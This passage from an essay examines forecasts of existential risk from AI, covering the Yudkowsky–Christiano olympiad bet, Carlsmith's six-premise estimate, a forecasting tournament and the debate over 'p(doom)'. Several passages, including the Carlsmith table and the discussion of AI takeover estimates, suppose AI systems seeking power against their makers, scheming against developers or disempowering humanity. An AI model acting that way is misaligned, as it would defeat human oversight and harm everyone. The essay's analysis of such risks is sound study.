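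Yudkowsky did give one number that people could check. In November 2021 he and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who expected more gradual progress, looked for a disagreement that the next few years would settle. They chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest of six very hard problems for school students. Christiano recorded the terms, which staked credibility but no money, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would reach gold-medal standard at one of the 2022 to 2025 contests. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%, though strictly he was predicting that the technical ability would exist by the end of 2025.

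In July 2025 Google and OpenAI announced systems that had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold, according to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025). A prediction market on the question resolved yes, with Christiano's agreement.

By Bayes' theorem, a neutral observer should multiply the odds favouring Yudkowsky over Christiano by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened, which is 16 ÷ 8 = 2. Someone who had trusted them equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much, or 67% to 33%, and someone who had trusted Christiano four times as much should now trust him only twice as much. If no AI had won, the ratio would have been 92 ÷ 84, or about 1.1 in Christiano's favour. Christiano worked out both updates in advance and called the one for an AI win "1 bit of epistemic credit", where a bit is one doubling of the odds.

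He later softened this, saying that neither man had thought hard about the question and that it would be reasonable to update very little. That seems right, and even at face value, an observer who trusted both men equally would need to see seven such wins in a row to favor the winner by more than 99 to 1. Both men had thought a gold medal unlikely. One of Christiano's readers put the chance at 30% and, when asked why, said it was "just an intuition". By the same rule, that reader beat Yudkowsky by a factor of 1.9, almost as much as Yudkowsky beat Christiano.

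Christiano had also given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which both systems failed to solve in 2025. Yudkowsky had given no figure for that question, so nobody can compare their forecasts on it.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Forecasts of catastrophe are harder to check than forecasts of medals, but splitting them into steps can make them less arbitrary. In April 2021 Joe Carlsmith, also at Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power against their makers' wishes would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. As *Power-seeking AI and existential risk* explains, he gave each step a probability, assuming all the earlier steps had happened, and multiplied the probabilities.

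| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans, understands its situation and outperforms humans at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
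| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. About a year later he raised it to more than 10% because AI was progressing faster than he had expected, according to *Carlsmith's Six-Premise Argument*. Small changes to the figures are enough to double the result. If the first five become 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, the product is about 10%, and few people could tell by introspection which set they believed.

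Nate Soares, who then ran Yudkowsky's institute, agreed in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that the risk was at least 5%, but he thought 5% was much too low. He used three broad steps, with probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. Yudkowsky calls the error he sees in estimates like Carlsmith's the multiple-stage fallacy. A commenter on Carlsmith's announcement, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, guessed that this fallacy explained much of the disagreement.

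The objection is that multiplying many probabilities gives too low an estimate for psychological reasons. People hesitate to say 97% even when a step is nearly certain. They also forget to estimate each step as if the earlier ones had happened. If AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, safety is probably hard and institutions probably respond badly, so AI is more likely to go on to take control. Some steps may also be unnecessary, since companies might build dangerous AI even without strong incentives.

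But the same habits can push an estimate up. Suppose a cautious person gives every step a probability of 80%. If disaster requires six things to go wrong, their estimate of disaster is 0.8^6, or 26%. If survival requires six things to go right, their estimate of survival is 26%, which leaves 74% for disaster. Erik Jenner made this point about a survey based on Carlsmith-style steps. He expected a survey listing many separate routes to disaster to produce far higher answers, and thought these would be just as unreliable.

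As with the collider, splitting an estimate into parts helps when people know more about the parts than about the whole and their errors are modest and independent. With five factors, each wrong by about a factor of two in a random direction, the final answer is typically wrong by less than a factor of five. Splitting misleads when one bias distorts every answer in the same direction. A simple precaution is to do the calculation twice, once for disaster and once for survival. If the answers are as far apart as 26% and 74%, the main lesson is that the number depends on the wording.

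### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether argument would bring such estimates together. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and involved 169 people. Some were experts on particular dangers, and the others were superforecasters, who had excellent records on short-range questions. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes the four stages they worked through. The organisers rewarded accuracy and written reasons that improved other people's forecasts. Because a correct forecast of extinction could never be rewarded afterwards, they judged long-range forecasts partly by how well participants predicted one another's answers.

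The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts put it at 12% or higher, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or lower. Few participants changed their minds during months of paid argument, and they had little new evidence to argue over. A later study traced many of their disagreements to basic differences in worldview that extended beyond AI.

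By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports that both groups had underestimated AI. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
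| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better on all four. If the results were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in their favour. But all four depend on whether AI improved faster than people expected in 2022, so they are close to being a single piece of evidence, and together favour the experts by perhaps two or four to one. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended existing trends. Forecasters expected too much of green hydrogen and of machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not simply sceptical of new technology.

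The institute had hoped to use forecasters' short-range accuracy to judge whose long-range fears to trust, but it found no correlation between the two. The superforecasters' 0.38% therefore deserves less deference than their general reputation suggests, at least on AI. The experts were less surprised by test scores, but that is weak evidence about extinction and hardly makes their 3% more credible.

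### Narayanan and Kapoor on policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, use the tournament's extinction figures as evidence in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They describe two good ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. An insurer can count accidents among similar drivers. An astronomer can combine data on thousands of small asteroid impacts with a physical model to estimate how often a huge one occurs. They argue that extinction by AI has no comparable cases and no reliable model, so estimates of it rest only on the forecaster's judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

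They argue that a good track record doesn't solve this, because ordinary scoring barely penalizes forecasters who overestimate the chance of rare events. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of everything and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster had the better logarithmic score, and around a trillion with squared errors. A test made up only of rare events would need far fewer forecasts, since if 300 independent events each had a 1% chance, the chance that none of them happened would be only about 5%. But there aren't 300 events similar to extinction by AI to test forecasters on.

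This is close to Yudkowsky's argument in 2008, when he wrote that checking a feeling of "one in a thousand" would take several thousand judgements. Narayanan and Kapoor are more tolerant than he was in that they don't object to such forecasts in research or private decisions. But they go further on government. They argue that a liberal state must justify burdensome restrictions to the people who bear them, that a guess is not an adequate justification, and that governments should therefore reject restrictions on AI development. Yudkowsky drew no such conclusion about the Large Hadron Collider. He thought CERN might have reason to leave it off even without numerical estimates.

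Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that officials understand the numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about technology because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would want a figure about a thousand times lower before using the word "optimist".

They would prefer governments to use forecasts of milestones, such as test scores and effects on the economy, because forecasters can build a track record on them. The tournament's results show that skilled people can do badly at these forecasts too, but their errors were known within three years.

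The best reply came from one of Narayanan and Kapoor's own readers, who pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, the two can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or, as they also claim, likely to make things worse. They want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why policies should not also have to help if it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to limit freedom. That is a defensible political principle, but it does not show how large the risk is.

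Rough figures can still show which decisions depend on the disagreement. Suppose a government values the loss from extinction at $1,000 trillion, and a safety measure would cut the risk by a tenth. If the measure costs $100 billion, it is worth buying if the risk is above 0.1%, and the superforecasters' and experts' medians are both above that. If it costs $1 trillion, the risk must be above 1%, and only the experts' median is that high.

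## The dispute over p(doom)

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. Tim Tyler, who says he began using the term in about 2009, used it in 2010 on LessWrong, the forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's blog posts. He was mocking Yudkowsky's institute, and wrote that anyone who wanted to know p(DOOM) should not ask an organisation that collects donations for saving the world. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used the term in a published discussion with the institute in late 2021, and it spread widely after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

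In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans and that he personally put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, called the term P(doom) "suddenly mainstream". Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected that most people who hear "10%" from someone with Hubinger's job will assume it is an expert estimate, although nobody has observed such an extinction and no field has a record of predicting one. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, thought the figure made a wild claim sound authoritative. She also wrote that the estimate ran to 2030, though Hubinger's decade ends in 2036.

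Hubinger had at least named an event and a period, which many people who give a p(doom) do not. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, commenting on Robins's *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (2025), put his p(doom) at 20% to 30% but the chance of literal extinction below 5%. Most of the difference came from futures in which people survive, perhaps even comfortably, but no longer control what happens to them. This astonished another reader, who had assumed that p(doom) meant the chance of extinction. *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)* (2025) points out that someone with a p(doom) of 20% could, without contradiction, put the chance of existential catastrophe at 90% or more, because the usual definition includes any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Such a loss would occur, for example, if an AI left people the solar system and kept the rest of the reachable universe.

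### Yudkowsky's five objections

Yudkowsky dislikes the term p(doom), though some readers assumed he had invented it. He explained why in a thread on X, posted some time after April 2022, which a LessWrong user later reposted as *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*. He wrote that he had spent two decades telling people to stop trading made-up AI timelines at parties, and that just as they seemed to be listening, they invented p(doom) to trade instead.

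His first complaint is that the chance of doom depends on what people do about it. One LessWrong commenter gave a 7% chance that any human would be alive in a hundred years, and 98% if all AI research somehow stopped immediately. That person's p(doom) is 93% or 2%, depending on whether research stops, which the term doesn't specify. The omission matters little to a private individual, whose choices barely affect the risk, but the difference between the two figures is what a government choosing a policy most needs to know.

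He also objects that people with the same number may have "wildly different models". For example, two people might both say 50%. One thinks that making AI safe is fairly easy but that companies will be too careless to do it. The other thinks that it is impossible with current methods but that governments may well ban AI development. The first will want safety rules and the second a ban, but they may think they agree because their numbers match.

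The next two objections restate the 2008 essay. Yudkowsky says that forcing intuitions into rough log-odds may "do violence" to the mind that holds them, so he does not force his own. He adds that most people lack the elementary training in calibration and prediction markets needed to express such a number meaningfully. One commenter on the repost had often seen him make the first claim but had never found a longer defence of it, and thought that greater clarity and the chance to check several numbers against one another outweighed the harm. In the experiments with national security officials, producing numbers made people more overconfident, which gives Yudkowsky some support, but the results also suggest that training helps. But training on questions with quick answers may not improve judgments about extinction. In the persuasion tournament, accuracy on short-range questions did not predict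 what people believed about long-range risks.

His last objection is that p(doom) works socially as "some sort of weird astrological sign", which stops people from thinking calmly about the facts. The 2008 essay had hinted at a similar problem when it said that invented numbers make a person feel more Bayesian, but that harm was only to the person using them. Another commenter on the repost had watched people with high figures advise one another to ignore anyone with a low one, and people with low figures do the same to those with high ones. Even *In partial defence of p(doom)* gives an example, since its author asks employees of AI companies for their number and concludes from an answer below 1% that the person probably doesn't know the arguments or is "maybe dumb in some ways".

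Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, refused to give a p(doom) figure in an interview. He said he was not confident in his answer, and that the habit of asking for off-the-cuff numbers made them seem more important than they are.

### Changes in log-odds

A LessWrong user called Orthonormal told Yudkowsky that he was partly to blame for p(doom). Yudkowsky had discussed humanity's survival in terms of remote log-odds in "Death with Dignity", a bleak post for April Fools' Day 2022, and Orthonormal thought p(doom) was a predictable result. Yudkowsky replied that he had urged people to improve the log-odds, whatever they were, and had never stated "an absolute number".

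The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. With logarithms to base 2, doubling the odds adds 1 to the log-odds. Suppose a pessimist puts the odds of human survival at 1 to 16, which is a probability of 5.9% and log-odds of −4. A safety project that doubles the odds brings them to 1 to 8, or 11.1%, with log-odds of −3. An optimist who starts at even odds, with log-odds of 0, and also expects the project to double them ends at 2 to 1, or 67%, with log-odds of 1. Both think the project adds 1 to the log-odds of survival, even though the pessimist's initial p(doom) is about 94% and the optimist's is 50%.

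Yudkowsky's distinction is therefore real, and people can often compare two safety projects without settling how likely doom is. But when someone calls survival remote, readers will naturally ask how remote, and the answer affects what a project is worth. The same doubling adds 17 percentage points to the optimist's chance of survival and only 5 to the pessimist's. If the odds started at 1 to 1,000, it would add about a tenth of a point. The mathematician Timothy Gowers points out that even this would be valuable. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers 2026), he calculates that lowering the risk of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives on average.

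### The minimum policy

Yudkowsky suggested replacing p(doom) with a question people could ask one another: "What is the minimum necessary and sufficient policy that you think would prevent extinction?" His institute, now usually called MIRI, gave its own answer in its 2024 communications strategy. It argued, without giving a percentage, that major powers must shut down frontier AI development worldwide and that "nothing less" would prevent disaster.

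The question can reveal beliefs that a percentage would hide. One respondent wanted a permanent global halt, enforced by a military treaty between the United States and China, if human-level AI needs far more computing power than current systems. The same person thought perhaps no policy could work if a training run costing under $50 million would be enough. Someone who disagrees can therefore focus on the cost of training.

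Several readers disliked the wording. It leaves unclear whether the United Nations, American regulators or the heads of the leading laboratories would adopt the policy. There also may be no "necessary" policy, because if either of two policies would prevent extinction, neither is necessary. Dropping the word would fix that. Defining what counts as preventing extinction is harder, since any policy leaves some risk. One reader asked whether Yudkowsky meant a policy that left a 50% chance of extinction, or 10%, or 1%. Another remembered him saying that he would accept any solution that brought the chance of doom down to 50%, but could not find the source.

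A defender of the question compared this to being told that a door won't close because its hinge is broken, and replying that a new hinge only has a certain probability of fixing it. The critic answered that doors are much easier to predict than the future, and that nobody in 1920 could usefully have named the minimum policy that would stop Germany from invading France within fifty years. Someone proposed a clearer standard, that the risk from AI should be no higher than the background risk of nuclear war, but that standard was itself a probability. People can explain how a policy would help without using numbers, but they need at least a rough number to say whether it would help enough.

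### What people learn from the number

Some researchers who plan safety work use probabilities constantly, though seldom a single p(doom). One commenter on the repost thinks about the risk of an AI takeover if AI systems turn out to scheme against their developers, the risk if they do not, and the risk if a responsible company has a three-year lead over its rivals. Such figures help researchers see which situations a project could improve. They also help people catch contradictions. If someone says there is a 50% chance that a company will build superintelligence under present conditions, and a 60% chance that everyone dies if one does, their p(doom) cannot be 10%, because those two figures imply at least 30%. The commenter thought it would be "crazy" never to give an overall estimate.

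Liron Shapira, who hosts the online show Doom Debates and asks every guest for a p(doom), makes a more modest claim. Replying in 2026 to a LessWrong post that had called the term a dumb meme, he conceded that if everyone's answer lay between 10% and 90%, arguing over 30% or 70% would waste time. But more than a third of his guests reject that range, either by giving a figure such as 0.1% or by disputing the question itself, so he thinks the answer yields about one bit of useful information, as much as a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. That is close to literally true, since a question that splits people one third to two thirds yields 0.92 bits.

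Shapira's example is a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark, whose p(doom) was above 90%, and the policy analyst Dean Ball, whose p(doom) was below 0.1%. Tegmark's odds of doom were at least 9 to 1 and Ball's at most 1 to 999, so Tegmark's were at least about nine thousand times higher. The words "likely" and "unlikely" would have hidden the size of that gap. Shapira believes the gap explains most of their disagreement about policy. It may, but a person can also settle on a policy first and then choose a number to suit it, and one debate can't show which came first.

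*In partial defence of p(doom)* agrees that p(doom) is of little use between two people who already know the arguments, but recommends it as a way to find out where a newcomer stands and then ask why. Its author's figure is about 80%. Most of the other 20% comes from the hope that the American government will stop anyone from building superintelligence, anywhere in the world, until people know how to do it safely. Someone who hears "80%" would probably not guess that the number is largely a forecast about politics.

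The critic Shapira was replying to would rather hear what has changed a person's mind. A pessimist might begin with odds of 99 to 1 that humanity will die out, learn of a promising safety technique, and end at 9 to 1. His p(doom) is still 90%, which sounds hopeless, but he has found evidence that favours survival by a factor of eleven. Another person can use that evidence without sharing his initial pessimism.

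### How Liam Robins reached 17.42%

In June 2025 Liam Robins, then a student at George Washington University, published one of the most fully explained estimates of p(doom). He started from Shapira's list of eleven claims, such as "AGI isn't coming soon" and "Intelligence yields moral goodness", each of which could keep a person from believing in doom. Robins gave most of them probabilities and combined these into a 30.63% chance of doom. He then reduced this to 2.76% by multiplying it by three "Bayes factors": 0.75 because earlier predictions of doom had failed, 0.2 because superforecasters were unworried, and 0.6 because AI developers and senior officials seemed unworried too.

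The last step is wrong because Bayes factors multiply odds, not probabilities. A probability of 30.63% is odds of about 0.44 to 1, and multiplying by all three factors gives 0.04 to 1, or 3.8%. One of Robins's readers noticed that his method also capped the result at 9%, the product of the three factors, even for someone who began certain of doom. The reader suspected that Robins would have chosen other factors if his first calculation had come out differently. Robins reported that he had believed the figure was between 1% and 5% before he started, and warned that such a convenient result should make people suspicious.

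Robins later gave the 2025 figures as 37.5% before the adjustments and 3.38% after them. According to the show notes for Doom Debates' *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, he revised the factors during a debate with Shapira, and his figure rose to 8%. In August 2026 he published *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, in which his answers to the eleven claims now gave 42.22%. He had become more confident that human-level AI would arrive by 2040 and less confident that intelligence brings goodness, but a series of alarming but survivable incidents had made him more hopeful that people would catch a dangerous AI in time.

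He also replaced the Bayes factors with a weighted average, 40% on his own figure and 60% on the superforecasters'. The Forecasting Research Institute had surveyed them in May and June 2026, and their median for an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 0.88%. This gives (0.4 × 42.22%) + (0.6 × 0.88%) = 17.42%. Applying each year's method to each year's starting figure shows where the increase came from.

| Starting figure | With the 2025 factors | With the 2026 average |
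|---|---|---|
| 37.5% (2025) | 3.4% | 15.5% |
| 42.22% (2026) | 3.8% | 17.4% |

A year of news about AI would have added less than half a percentage point under the old method, whereas the new method would have added twelve points with no news at all. Robins says that most of the increase came from the method and that the 60% weight is "largely arbitrary". A weight of 50% would have given 21.5%, and 70% would have given 13.3%. He also mentions that he could have averaged on a logarithmic scale, and averaging the log-odds with the same weights gives 4.9%. Even the first digit of the estimate therefore depends on these choices, and the decimals carry no information. The survey question was also about an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity, which is not what Robins means by doom.

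But the exercise did some good. Because Robins had published his steps, a government official could tell him in 2025 that he greatly overestimated what senior officials knew and should drop that factor. Robins dropped it in 2026 and called his earlier view naive. Hanson had recommended this discipline to Yudkowsky in 2008. The intermediate figure is also more useful to other people than the headline figure, because anyone who averages the headline 17.42% with the superforecasters' estimate will count the superforecasters twice.

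The same distinction may explain some conflicting reports of scientists' estimates. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* puts the p(doom) of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, at 10% to 20%, while *In partial defence of p(doom)* puts it above 50%. Both could be right if the higher figure is his own reading of the evidence and the lower one also takes into account the views of people who disagree with him.

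### Yudkowsky's own certainty

Cosmos Institute also puts Yudkowsky at "roughly 95–100 percent", but does not quote him. In *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk*, which announced the debate, Shapira gave his own p(doom) as "on the order of 50%" and called this similar to Yudkowsky's position.

Yudkowsky's public statements are more categorical than a percentage. He and Nate Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they describe the claim in the title as "an easy call". The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who puts the chance of misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone at 2.6%, took them to mean that doom is practically guaranteed. He calls them overconfident in his review, *Against If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

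Max Harms, a researcher at their institute, replied in *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that the review had mistaken the book's thesis. The book argues that if anyone builds superintelligence with modern methods, everyone will die, not that readers should believe this with more than 90% probability. A critic can attack the prediction that everyone will die by describing how people would survive. The 90% figure is a claim about the strength of the evidence, so a critic can attack it by showing that the evidence is thin, even if the prediction turns out to be true. Harms shares the authors' pessimism but thinks a non-expert who becomes equally pessimistic after reading one short book is probably making a mistake.

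This makes Yudkowsky's public statements consistent with his rule. In 2008 he objected to invented numbers but still allowed himself words such as "surely", so he can say that everyone will die without saying how sure he is. But Harms's distinction has limits. People who assert something without qualification normally imply that they are confident of it, and "an easy call" describes the authors' confidence as well as AI. Readers deciding how seriously to take the warning will translate it into some degree of belief, and existing translations range from about even odds to near certainty.

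Part of that range may come from the "if" in the title. Suppose someone thinks there is a 95% chance that everyone dies if a company builds superintelligence with modern methods, and a 50% chance that a company does so. That person's p(doom) from this cause is 47.5%. A journalist would report 95% after asking about the danger of the technology, but 47.5% after asking about the fate of humanity. Harms makes a similar complaint about people who reason that their p(doom) is low because humanity might stop. He thinks the authors predict doom if superintelligence is built and hope if humanity stops, and that giving a single number obscures both predictions.

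Cosmos Institute objects to all such figures, arguing that no observation could show that a p(doom) of 95% or 50% was wrong. That goes too far when the event and the date are clear. If humanity reached the date safely, the rule used to score Yudkowsky's bet with Christiano would favour an estimate of 50% over one of 95% by ten to one. The claim in the book's title would be outright false if someone built superintelligence with modern methods and people survived. But the claim has no deadline, so nobody can score it until someone builds such a system.
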